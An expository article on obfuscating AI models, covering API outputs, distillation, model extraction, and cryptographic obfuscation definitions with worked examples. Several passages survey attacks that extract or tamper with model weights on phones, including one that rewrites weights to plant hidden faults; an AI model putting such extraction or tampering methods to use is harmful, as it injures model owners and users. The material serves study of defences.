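# What Obfuscating an AI Model Can Hide Beyond What Its Answers Reveal

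## Obfuscated models, query access and distillation

Model obfuscation means converting a trained AI model into a form that still runs but that nobody can usefully read. An owner with a good enough method could give the converted model to a stranger, who could run it but would learn nothing more by looking inside. Cryptographers have worked on the same problem for ordinary programs since the early 2000s. AI models pose an extra difficulty because their outputs are valuable on their own. Anyone who can run a model can train a second model on its outputs. Obfuscation does not prevent this, because the obfuscated model has to return the same outputs as the original. Even a perfect method therefore hides only what the outputs do not reveal, and it is not obvious how much that is.

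### What a model returns

A model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, and produces an output. A neural network computes the output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds some more, and applies a fixed operation to the results. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers and the added numbers are the weights. Training sets them, and they then determine what the network computes. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) put the file of weights for a leading model at several terabytes and called such models the "crown jewels" of the companies that train them.

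Most customers never receive that file. They have query access, also known as black-box access, which means they can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe this as the usual arrangement for commercial machine learning. The customer's software sends an input through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's computers run the model and return the result without the architecture or the weights.

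The amount of information returned for each query varies. In increasing order of detail, an image classifier might return only a label, such as "cat", a probability for every label on its list, or logits, which are the raw scores behind those probabilities. The network converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 and 0 for "cat" and "dog" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, so someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell the two cases apart.

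A language model does the same thing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one token according to the probabilities, and the process repeats. The customer usually sees only the text, but some services can also return the logarithms of the probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns them for each token in the reply and for up to five likely alternatives at each position. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows the same kind of list for Gemini models. OpenAI's API reference still lists the option, though according to *Create chat completion* the supported settings differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

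Reasoning models can also output a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Providers disagree about whether customers should have it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the Claude documentation, no setting returns the raw trace. Recent Claude models leave the field empty by default, and customers can request a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers summaries on request, and its guide to reasoning models lists some of its rules on reusing hidden reasoning among its "safeguards against distillation". By contrast, *Thinking Mode*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes an interface that returns the trace with the answer. An older DeepSeek page invited customers to distil the trace, although the same interface rejected requests for log probabilities. Query access to different models may therefore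 provide very different material to copy from.

### Why an owner would obfuscate a model

An owner has little need to obfuscate a model until it has to leave the owner's private servers. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that run on phones, gives the usual reasons for shipping one: the user's data stays on the device, replies come faster without a trip to a server, and the app works offline. But the weights then sit on hardware the owner does not control.

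Extracting a model's weights from a phone app can be very easy. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) points out that standard model files for phones store their weights in plaintext, and Huang and colleagues describe a tool that unpacks an app and looks for file names ending in .tflite. Encryption gives limited protection because the phone has to decrypt the model before running it, and other tools in the survey then copy the decrypted weights out of memory.

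Obfuscation aims to close this gap by keeping the model unreadable even while it runs. The methods now available for phones are more modest. They rename parts of the network, insert extra layers and shortcuts, or move the weights somewhere harder to reach. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* moves the weights from the model file into the compiled library that runs it, so a thief has to reverse-engineer the library. Making theft harder is a reasonable goal, but this is far from making it impossible. ArrowMatch, an attack in the survey by Huang and colleagues, defeats some disguises of this general sort. It recovers lightly disguised weights by comparing their directions, as vectors, with those of publicly available pre-trained weights.

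Cryptographers want something much stronger. The blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) explains it with two people. Alice receives the obfuscated code and can run it and take it apart. Sam gets the original program sealed inside an armoured box, so he can only send inputs and read outputs. The obfuscation is secure if Alice learns no more than Sam could. Suppose the programmer left a rude remark about a colleague in a source code comment. Sam could not find it, so Alice should not be able to either. But if the program prints the colleague's phone number whenever a user types "help", both can get the number, and no obfuscator could prevent that.

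Cryptographers struggled to turn this picture into an achievable definition, and the strictest version is impossible for programs in general. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, says that a weaker version, indistinguishability obfuscation, is the only kind with provable resistance to reverse engineering, but that it scales badly. Assuming the obfuscator works in practice, Alice knows only what Sam could find out. But Sam can find out a lot, because he can query the model for as long as he likes.

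### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Toner traces the original form to Google researchers in 2015, who designed it for image and speech recognition. In that form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of from labels alone. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Each of the teacher's probabilities is raised to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. This gives the unlikely options more weight in training, which is useful because they carry information that a label leaves out. For example, scores of 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "wolf" indicate that the dog in a photograph looks somewhat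 like a wolf.

With today's language models, distillation often means prompting the teacher for a large number of answers and training the student on them. This cruder method requires only the text of the answers.

Developers routinely distil their own models, because a small student costs less to run than a large teacher. Google's Gemini Flash models are students of larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three rival laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, calls the technique "widely used and legitimate". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Adversarial Distillation* that authorised distillation can train the student on the teacher's internal activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, whereas an unauthorised copier often has only the outputs. Such a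 copier's success depends partly on how many outputs they can collect and how much computing power they can use for training.

### Four goals for a copier

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from query access, whether by distillation or by more direct methods. Jagielski and colleagues rank four meanings of "copy" from hardest to easiest to achieve: identical weights, functional equivalence, fidelity and task accuracy. A very small classifier is enough to show the differences.

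Suppose a cold store uses a model to flag deliveries that arrive too warm, meaning above 5°C. For a temperature of x degrees, the model computes the score ReLU(x − 4) − 2 and outputs "warm" if the score is above zero. This happens only above 6°C, so the model's limit is one degree too high. The owner tests it on five deliveries, at 1, 3, 5.5, 7 and 9 degrees. It classifies four correctly but passes the one at 5.5 as cold.

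The most ambitious copier wants identical weights, but no number of queries can guarantee them. If we double the numbers inside the ReLU in the network above and halve the multiplier outside it (which was 1), the score becomes ½ × ReLU(2x − 8) − 2, which equals the old score at every temperature. The same change works on any neuron in any ReLU network, with any positive factor. Jagielski and colleagues add that shuffling the neurons within a layer, or inserting a dead neuron that never contributes to the output, also leaves the answers unchanged. A copier who sees only answers can at best find some member of this large family of interchangeable networks.

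A copy is functionally equivalent to the original if the two agree on every possible input. The rescaled network meets this standard. Whether another network does can depend on what the service returns. A copy with the simpler score x − 6 gives the same label as the original at every temperature, so it is functionally equivalent if the service returns only labels. It is not equivalent if the service returns scores, because at 0°C the original's score is −2 and the copy's is −6.

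Fidelity, a looser standard, measures how often the copy gives the same output as the original, mistakes included, on a stated set of inputs. A copy that switches to "warm" at 6.5°C has perfect fidelity on the five test deliveries because it repeats the original's error at 5.5°C. A delivery at 6.2°C, for example, would expose the difference.

Task accuracy measures how often the copy is right, regardless of how the original answers. A copy that switches at 5°C gets all five deliveries right. This makes it a better model than the original but a less faithful copy, because it disagrees with the original wherever the original is wrong.

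| Model | Output at 5.5°C (truly warm) | Output at 6.2°C (truly warm) | Task accuracy on the five tests | Fidelity on the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, switches at 6°C | cold | warm | 4 of 5 | n/a |
| Copy with rescaled weights | cold | warm | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Copy that switches at 6.5°C | cold | cold | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Copy that switches at 5°C | warm | warm | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

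Which rows of this table matter depends on the copier's goal. A company that wants a competing product cares about task accuracy and has no use for the original's mistakes. An attacker who wants to fool the original needs a copy that reproduces those mistakes, because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, inputs designed to mislead a copy are more likely to mislead the original too when the copy has high fidelity.

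Fidelity is harder to define for a language model than for a cold store. Two replies can mean the same thing with hardly a word in common, so anyone who measures agreement between chatbots first has to decide what counts as agreement. Jagielski and colleagues' formal definition allows any measure of similarity, but they used only matching labels.

### What an owner may want to keep

Owners who worry about copying may want to protect the model's behaviour, the weights as something people can modify, or their control over who uses the model and how much.

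Customers pay for a model's behaviour. If a model writes unusually good code, its owner doesn't want rival models to match it. A copier can reproduce this behaviour without seeing the model's weights, and fidelity and task accuracy measure how much of it the copier has reproduced.

The weights matter separately because whoever has them in usable form can change the model. Toner notes that a thief can modify a stolen model or build on it without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Attacks on phone models show this on a small scale. These models usually arrive in a form that runs but does not support further training. Huang and colleagues describe one tool that converts them back into trainable models and another attack that rewrites selected weights to plant hidden faults. Toner argues that distillation cannot steal a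 model wholesale in this way and serves only as one part of a larger training process. This is true of the original's weights, but the student has its own weights, which its trainer can change freely, so how much this should reassure the original's owner depends on how good the student is.

The owner of a model on a server controls its use and can charge for each query, refuse some requests and close accounts with unusual activity. Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring and limited access among a provider's defences against extraction. A model shipped to a customer has none of these controls unless someone builds them in. The customer can run it unobserved for as long as they like, paying only for electricity, and can keep every output as training data for a student model. For this reason, schemes such as *OML* and *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*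 try to combine hidden weights with some control over who may run the model.

Obfuscation changes the form of a model's code but not its outputs, so whether it can protect the model's weights or behaviour depends partly on how much those outputs reveal. Outputs sometimes reveal weights, even when the code is obfuscated. Anyone holding the copy can observe its behaviour, but some behaviour may be too complicated to learn from any realistic number of queries, and obfuscation might protect that.

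## What the definitions of obfuscation promise

In the story of Alice and Sam, Alice holds the obfuscated code and should learn no more than Sam, who can only send inputs to a sealed box. A mathematical definition has to specify what counts as learning and how much computation Alice and Sam may use. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) gave such a definition and also proposed a weaker one. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) added a third. Only the weaker guarantees are available for programs in general, so an owner who wants to obfuscate a model needs to know what they cover.

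### Virtual black-box obfuscation

The definitions concern Boolean circuits, which compute with AND, OR and NOT gates on a fixed number of input bits. Any program with inputs of a fixed length has an equivalent circuit, so "program" and "circuit" are interchangeable here. Let C be a circuit, |C| its size, and C(x) its output on input x. An obfuscator O takes C and outputs a new circuit, O(C). It may use randomness, so two runs on the same circuit can produce different circuits.

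All three definitions require that O(C) compute the same function as C and that |O(C)| ≤ p(|C|) for some fixed polynomial p. The size limit is loose, since with p(k) = k² a circuit of a million gates could become one of a trillion.

Virtual black-box obfuscation adds a security condition. For every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit C of size k,

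|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^k) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

On the left, A receives the obfuscated code and outputs 1 or 0, for example to answer "does the hidden key start with a 1?" The simulator S has to do about as well without the code. The superscript C means that S can query C, as Sam can. The input 1^k is a string of k ones, which by convention gives S the size of C and lets S's running time grow with that size. Pr is the probability over the random choices of A, S and O. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input. A function is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k¹⁰ and every other fraction of this form, as 2^(−k) does.

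Barak and colleagues allowed the attacker only one bit of output because they set out to prove an impossibility result, and such a result is strongest when it rules out even the weakest requirement. Definitions that allow more output are easy to rule out. If A could output anything, it could output O(C) itself, which is a working program. The simulator would then have to build a working program from queries, and for some functions no efficient procedure can do that. They proved that no obfuscator can meet even the one-bit requirement for programs in general.

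### Comparing programs with each other

The weaker definitions drop Sam and compare programs with other programs. An obfuscator provides indistinguishability obfuscation if for every efficient attacker A there is a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

A receives one obfuscated circuit and must determine which of the two circuits it came from. The inequality means that A can hardly do better than guess at random. The shorthand is O(C₁) ≈ O(C₂), where ≈ means that no efficient procedure can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage.

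The cold-store model's score was ReLU(x − 4) − 2, and its rescaled version gave identical scores. If we write both as circuits of equal size and the owner obfuscates one, then under this definition nobody can efficiently tell which one it was.

It is harder to say what else the definition hides. Barak and colleagues point out that a crude procedure satisfies it. The procedure goes through all circuits of size |C| in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as C. Since C₁ and C₂ lead to the same output, no one can tell from it which of the two was obfuscated. The procedure is far too slow to use, and Goldwasser and Rothblum also object that it may reveal a small, tidy program for the function, which can give away a lot.

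Their own definition, best-possible obfuscation, is about information from the start. For every efficient learner L there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size that compute the same function (and have long enough inputs),

L(O(C₁)) ≈ S(C₂).

The learner L receives the obfuscated version of C₁ and may output whatever it extracts, at any length. The simulator S has much more to work with than Sam, because it receives the full code of C₂. S can therefore extract from C₂ anything that L can extract from the obfuscated program. C₂ can be any equivalent program of that size, so the obfuscated program leaks no more than the least revealing one that anybody could write.

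### Why the two weaker definitions coincide

Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that, for efficient obfuscators, indistinguishability and best-possible obfuscation are the same thing. Both halves of the proof are short.

Suppose first that O is a best-possible obfuscator. The definition gives a simulator S for the "empty" learner, which outputs the obfuscated circuit unchanged. So O(C₁) ≈ S(C₂) whenever C₁ and C₂ have the same size and function. This includes the case where both circuits are C₂, so O(C₂) ≈ S(C₂) too. If each of these gaps is at most a negligible ε, the gap between O(C₁) and O(C₂) is at most 2ε. That is also negligible, so O is an indistinguishability obfuscator.

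Now suppose that O is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, and let L be any efficient learner. A simulator S that is given only C₂ can obfuscate it and run L on the result, so that S(C₂) = L(O(C₂)). We know that O(C₁) ≈ O(C₂). Running L on both can't create a detectable difference, because anyone who could detect one could also tell O(C₁) from O(C₂). So L(O(C₁)) ≈ S(C₂), as the definition of best-possible obfuscation requires.

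The second half works only if O is efficient, because the simulator has to run it. The alphabetical search is an indistinguishability obfuscator, but a simulator that ran it would take exponential time.

A virtual black-box obfuscator O, where one exists, also meets the weaker definitions. Suppose two circuits C₁ and C₂ have the same size and function, and some efficient test outputs 1 with probability 0.7 on O(C₁) and 0.5 on O(C₂). By the virtual black-box definition, a simulator that can only query the circuit must output 1 with a probability negligibly close to the test's in each case. But both circuits give the same answer to every query, so the simulator outputs 1 with the same probability for both, and that probability can't be negligibly close to both 0.7 and 0.5. No such test can exist, so O is an indistinguishability obfuscator and, if it is efficient, also a best-possible obfuscator.

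### A password in a decision diagram

The reverse is false, at least for a restricted kind of program. Goldwasser and Rothblum show this with ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that read the bits of their input in a fixed order. Each box checks one bit and has one arrow to follow for 0 and another for 1, until the path reaches "accept" or "reject".

A diagram that checks the three-bit password 101 can have three boxes. The first sends a 1 to the second box and a 0 to "reject". The second sends a 0 to the third box and a 1 to "reject", and the third accepts only a 1. Another diagram could compute the same function with extra boxes, for example by reading the remaining bits of an input that has already failed. But every function has exactly one smallest diagram, its canonical form, and an efficient procedure reduces any diagram of manageable size to it.

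This gives a simple obfuscator, which reduces the diagram and outputs the result. The simulator does the same with C₂. Because the canonical form depends only on the function, the two outputs are identical, and even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't tell them apart. Few kinds of program allow a guarantee this strong. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that a guarantee against such attackers is impossible even for a simple class of logical formulas, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, contrary to a widely held belief in complexity theory.

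So the obfuscation is perfect by the best-possible standard, yet anyone can read the password, 1, 0, 1, by following the path to "accept". Sam would have to guess. With a 128-bit password, a trillion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 1 in 2⁸⁸, and if they all failed, he could do no better than guess each bit at random. The obfuscator therefore fails completely by the virtual black-box standard.

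There is no contradiction here, because anyone can recover a password by reducing any diagram that checks it. The obfuscator still hides everything that a diagram can hide, which doesn't include the password.

Goldwasser and Rothblum call this separation weak because it requires the obfuscator's output to be a decision diagram too. General circuits can hide a password. One method scrambles the password p with a function R that is hard to reverse and stores only R(p). To check an input x, the circuit computes R(x) and compares it with R(p). The cleanest security proof treats R as a random function that everyone can query, but other password checkers rely on more concrete, though strong, cryptographic assumptions. When the comparison includes such circuits, a best-possible obfuscator must also hide the password, provided that the sizes match.

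### Size and padding

The definition compares only circuits of the same size. Suppose the plain password checker has 500 gates and the scrambled one needs 20,000. If the owner obfuscates the plain checker as it stands, the definition guarantees that the result leaks no more than other 500-gate checkers do. That guarantee may be worthless, since every checker that small might give the password away.

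The remedy is to pad the checker with 19,500 gates that do nothing, then obfuscate it. The padded checker P and the scrambled checker V have the same size and compute the same function, so O(P) ≈ O(V). An attacker who holds O(P) therefore learns nothing they couldn't learn from O(V). Anyone with V could produce O(V) by running the obfuscator, so O(V) reveals no more than V does. If V reveals nothing beyond what query access reveals, neither does O(P).

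The owner doesn't have to write V or know what it looks like, as long as V exists and the padding is enough to match its size. Barak and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O with any other method, however slow, whose output size depends only on the size of its input. If the other method makes two circuits hard to tell apart, O does so almost as well once the owner has padded both circuits to the size of that method's output.

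Because of this, researchers who want virtual black-box security for a new function now only have to show that some obfuscator achieves it, as *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Every indistinguishability obfuscator then achieves it too, given enough padding.

In practice, an owner who doesn't know the size of the smallest program that keeps the secret can only guess how much padding is enough. More padding strengthens the guarantee by bringing more programs into the comparison, but the obfuscator then enlarges a program that the padding has already made bigger.

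### What this means for a neural network

These definitions apply to programs that compute on bits, whereas neural networks compute on real numbers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that converts the network into a Boolean circuit, applies an indistinguishability obfuscator, and converts the result back into a network. The final network behaves only approximately like the original because the conversions round numbers.

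Rounding also affects which networks count as equivalent under the guarantee, since two circuits must give the same output, down to the last bit, on every input. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, so adding the same neurons in a different order can slightly change a network's output. A conversion that uses whole-number arithmetic avoids this problem. For simplicity, we assume from here on that all arithmetic is exact.

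The guarantee then covers reordering and rescaling a network's neurons, since neither changes the function the network computes. If the original and altered networks are padded to the same size, no efficient attacker can tell from the obfuscated copy which one the owner started with.

Other designs have their own changes of this kind, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects many of them. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain attention layers that compare tokens using two weight matrices. In the standard form of attention, these matrices affect the comparison only through their product, so we can multiply one by the inverse of a matrix g and the other by the transpose of g without changing the result. If the matrices have 128 columns each, g contains 16,384 numbers. Almost any choice of those numbers works, and an obfuscated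 copy also hides which choice was made.

Obfuscation can also erase watermarks, which the owner may not want. If the owner marks each customer's copy by hiding a serial number in the order of the neurons, obfuscation removes it, because the result has to look the same whatever the order was. More generally, Barak and colleagues prove that if efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, even a very weak scheme for marking programs without changing what they compute is impossible, under a mild condition on program size. Their proof uses the obfuscator to remove the mark.

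A thief loses little by not knowing which version of the network the owner held. A version with shuffled neurons runs just as well as the original and is just as easy to fine-tune (train further for a new purpose). The owner therefore cares whether the thief can recover any usable version.

The decision diagrams are a reason for caution here, because many networks also have something like a canonical form. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) studies ReLU networks made of fully connected layers, with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer. It proves that each such architecture has an open set of weight settings that the network's function determines completely, apart from reordering and rescaling neurons. Because the set is open, any small enough change to one of these settings gives another setting in the set, so they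 are not isolated cases.

They also show that the function can depend on as many independent directions in weight space as there are parameters (weights and biases), minus one for each hidden neuron. Consider a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output. It has 20,301 parameters and 200 hidden neurons, so the function can depend on 20,101 directions. For a network in the open set, reordering and rescaling hide only 200 scale factors and the order of the neurons, because the network's behaviour already determines everything else.

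For these networks we can build an obfuscator like the one for decision diagrams. It works through the hidden layers in order. In each layer, it rescales the vector of each neuron's incoming weights and bias to length one, adjusts the outgoing weights to compensate, and then sorts the neurons by their incoming weights. Any two networks in the set with the same architecture and function end up identical. The procedure is therefore a perfect best-possible obfuscator for this set, and its output is an ordinary network that anyone can read and fine-tune. It would turn both versions of the cold-store model into √17 × ReLU((x − 4)/√17) − 2, which hides almost nothing.

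Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks that need every neuron but whose weights can still vary in less obvious ways without changing the function. Sorting and rescaling would not bring all versions of such a network to the same form, so that procedure would not be a best-possible obfuscator for these networks.

The method of Kalavasis and colleagues offers a stronger guarantee than sorting, because its guarantee covers all equivalent circuits of the padded size, including those that look nothing like a neural network. The definition leaves open whether any of these circuits hides every usable set of weights. If even one does, the obfuscated copy hides them too. But if an efficient method can extract a fine-tunable network from any circuit that computes the model's function, that method also works on the obfuscated copy.

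Grillo and Montúfar's theorem shows that, for some networks, the function a network computes determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling. This doesn't settle the question either, because calculating the weights could still take an unreasonable amount of time. A password checker's behaviour also determines its password, but a well-designed circuit can still hide it.

### How much a relative guarantee is worth

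Goldwasser and Rothblum acknowledge that their definition gives "no absolute guarantee" about what stays hidden. They still consider it meaningful, partly because people obfuscate programs every day with methods that have no proof of security. By comparison, it is useful to know that no other program of the same size would have leaked less. The definition also ensures that some details stay hidden, such as a rude remark in the source code, because an equally large program could contain harmless filler in its place.

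This is a reasonable defence, but the least leaky program may still leak everything. In their impossibility proof, Barak and colleagues used programs whose original source code can be quickly reconstructed from any program that computes the same function. A best-possible obfuscator therefore has to give away their source code too, and it still meets its definition. These programs are contrived, and nothing suggests that a trained model resembles them.

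Goldwasser and Rothblum's paper gives an even stranger example. If P = NP, which roughly means that whenever a solution is easy to check, it is also easy to find, then an efficient procedure could reduce any circuit to the smallest equivalent one. This procedure would be a best-possible obfuscator for all circuits, yet it would hide hardly anything, because most of modern cryptography would be broken, including the scrambled password checker.

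Cryptographers can now construct indistinguishability obfuscation, but its security depends on the assumption that certain computational problems are hard, as Kalavasis and colleagues note. The existence of these constructions doesn't settle what they would hide in a particular model. Gupte and colleagues describe a wide gap that remains after decades of research between the functions researchers know how to obfuscate in the virtual black-box sense and those they know can't be obfuscated that way. The positive results cover very specific functions, such as password checks, which are very different from a trained language model.

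An owner who wants assurance that obfuscation protects a model's weights therefore needs evidence that some program small enough to be practical could hide them. No such program exists if an attacker can learn the model's function from queries alone.

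## Why a function learnable from queries gains nothing from obfuscation

If someone can work out what a program computes from queries alone, obfuscating the program can't keep its function secret. Less obviously, such programs are also the easiest to obfuscate. They can be obfuscated even under the virtual black-box definition, which no obfuscator can meet for all programs, and the proof takes only a few lines. Barak and colleagues call them "trivially obfuscatable". Wee's *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (2005) credits the observation to *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation*, by Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai.

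### The argument

A class of functions is learnable from queries if some efficient procedure, the learner, can query any function in the class and output a program that computes it. For now, the learner must be exact, meaning its program agrees with the function on every input.

Suppose an owner wants to obfuscate a circuit C from a class that an efficient learner can learn exactly from queries. The obfuscator runs the learner, answers its queries by running C, then discards C and outputs the program h that the learner produces. h computes the right function because the learner is exact. It also can't be too large, because an efficient learner doesn't run long enough to write a huge program.

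To prove security, we need a simulator that does as well as the attacker A using only queries to C. The simulator runs the same learner, passes the learner's queries on to C, gives the resulting program to A and repeats whatever A outputs. A can't notice any difference, because the obfuscator and the simulator followed the same procedure and got the same answers. If the learner makes random choices, the two programs may differ on a particular run, but they come from the same distribution. So

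Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] = Pr[S^C(1^k) = 1].

The definition allows a negligible gap between the two sides, but here the gap is zero, even if A can output a whole program instead of a single bit.

The owner has a perfect security proof, but the function is still unprotected. In terms of the earlier story, Alice learns no more from the code than Sam learns from the sealed box, but only because Sam can also get a complete working program. A more sophisticated obfuscator wouldn't help, because its output would still have to answer queries correctly, and anyone holding it could run the learner on it to obtain h.

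### Four queries or 2¹²⁸ guesses

Suppose a courier's program quotes a price in euros:

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃ + 4.

Here x₁ is the parcel's weight in kilograms, x₂ is the number of days the customer will wait, and x₃ is the number of zones the parcel crosses. A query with all three inputs at zero returns 4. Setting each input to 1 in turn, with the others at zero, returns 6, 3 and 9. Subtracting 4 from each gives the coefficients 2, −1 and 5, so four queries reveal the whole price list. Learning a linear function with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

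This works only if the customer knows that the price is linear. If the courier added a term x₁x₂ to the price, all four answers would stay the same. Learnability is therefore a property of a class of functions, and the class represents what the attacker already knows. Lynn and colleagues make a similar point about secrecy, using a program that sorts its input and then signs it with a secret key. If the programs in the class differ only in their keys, an obfuscator has to hide the key but can leave the sorting method visible.

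By contrast, a password checker, which accepts one secret string and rejects everything else, is hard to learn from queries. With a 128-bit secret, q different guesses succeed with probability q/2¹²⁸. Zhandry (2016), in *Notes for Lecture 2*, uses the same kind of count in a proof that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible in general. A learner that hasn't found the secret can do little better than output a program that rejects everything. That program can't serve as the obfuscated checker because it would also reject the correct password.

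These two examples are closely related. For the secret 101, consider the score x₁ − x₂ + x₃, which has a plus sign wherever the secret has a 1 and a minus sign wherever it has a 0. The score reaches its maximum of 2 only when the input is 101. If the secret had 128 bits and a service returned the score, an attacker could learn the secret in 128 queries, one for each bit. A service that returned only whether the score had reached its maximum would be a password checker, and the attacker would have to guess the whole secret.

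This also limits a claim by Lynn and colleagues, who give a single layer of threshold gates as an example of something learnable. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set limit. Their claim is right for gates that only count how many of certain inputs are on, but a gate with negative weights can check a password, which no efficient algorithm can learn from queries.

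### What the trivial obfuscator hides

The learner never sees the original code, so the program it produces can't reveal how the owner wrote that code, which may be worth hiding. Suppose the courier's program first computes the cost of a delivery, 1.5x₁ + 3x₃ + 2, and then adds a profit margin of 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ + 2. The learned formula contains only the total. Infinitely many other combinations of cost and margin give the same total, so no amount of computing power can recover the courier's margin from it. A rival could copy every price but wouldn't know how far the courier could cut them before losing money.

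An owner may also want to hide a method. Barak and colleagues imagine that Alice has discovered a fast way to factor large numbers. She wants to sell a program that uses it to break a common form of encryption, but without revealing the method to the buyer. If the program's function were learnable, the trivial obfuscator would remove every trace of her method, although the learned program might run more slowly.

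Watermarks disappear too, as they do under indistinguishability obfuscation. Barak and colleagues note that if the program is learnable, anyone can remove the mark by running the learner.

Replacing the code with a tidy equivalent program is much riskier when the function is hard to learn, because it gives the attacker something they could not get from queries. Goldwasser and Rothblum raised this objection to the alphabetical search.

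### Functions that are hard to learn

An efficient exact learner for a class of functions provides an obfuscator for that class, so a class that cannot be obfuscated has no such learner. The programs that Barak and colleagues used to prove their impossibility result therefore cannot be learned exactly and efficiently from queries.

The argument uses two programs, C and D. C outputs a secret string β when its input is another secret string α, and outputs zeros otherwise. D takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Alice has obfuscated versions of both, so she can feed C to D and get a 1. Sam can only query the two programs, so he will almost certainly see nothing except zeros, and he can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. To get a 1 from D as Alice does, he would need a program that computes the same function as C. An algorithm that learned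 C from queries would give him one.

The full proof combines C and D into a single program. It also adds an encryption scheme, because a circuit's input is too short to hold the circuit's own code. Lynn and colleagues note that the attack on the combined program always succeeds, and that its running time is roughly the square of the program's. If factoring is hard, such programs can be built with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates.

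Obfuscation can still benefit some functions that are hard to learn. Wee showed how to obfuscate a password checker using a permutation, a function that scrambles each n-bit string into a different n-bit string. The obfuscator scrambles the password repeatedly and stores one bit computed from each round. For a 128-bit password, it stores 384 bits, and a given wrong password matches all of them with probability 1 in 2³⁸⁴.

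The proof assumes that an attacker can reverse the permutation only slightly more efficiently than by guessing, which is a very strong assumption. Wee also proved that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If someone found a much faster way than trying every input to find one that a circuit accepts, they could use it on the obfuscated checker to find the password, so no obfuscator for password checkers could exist.

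Password checkers can be both unlearnable and obfuscatable only because the definition limits the attacker to one bit of output. Wee proved that without this limit, a class of functions can be obfuscated exactly when it is learnable. Learnable classes have the trivial obfuscator, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose a simulator with query access can produce programs that no efficient test can distinguish from the obfuscated circuit. One test runs the program on an input y and checks the answer, so the simulated program must usually be right on y, about three times out of four in Wee's proof. The learner runs the simulator n² times, or 16,384 times for 128-bit inputs, and takes a majority vote of the resulting programs. The chance of an error on any one input is then so small that its sum over all 2ⁿ inputs is negligible, so this procedure is an exact learner.

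So under the strongest definition, a function can be obfuscated only if obfuscation protects nothing about it. Under the one-bit definition, obfuscation can be useful, but only for functions that are hard to learn and that some obfuscator still works on.

### Learners that are only nearly right

So far we have made the strong assumption that the learner's program matches C on every input. Suppose instead that its program h agrees with C on 99% of inputs. The simulator can still produce h from queries, but an obfuscator that outputs h would release a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs. The owner could release a disguised version of C itself, but then Alice would have a program that is always right, while Sam could build only one that is nearly always right. The proof would no longer show that Alice had learned nothing beyond what queries reveal.

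How much the last 1% matters depends on the function. A program that rejects everything agrees with the password checker on all but one of the 2¹²⁸ inputs, and building it takes no queries. Barak and colleagues raise the same problem with programs that verify digital signatures. To rule out such useless approximations, they require the obfuscated program to be right on each input with high probability over the obfuscator's random choices. The program that rejects everything fails this test because it is always wrong on the correct password. Barak and colleagues prove that obfuscation remains impossible in general under this requirement, which is looser than exact correctness. They leave open whether it is possible if the program only has to be right on most inputs drawn from some distribution, such as the uniform one.

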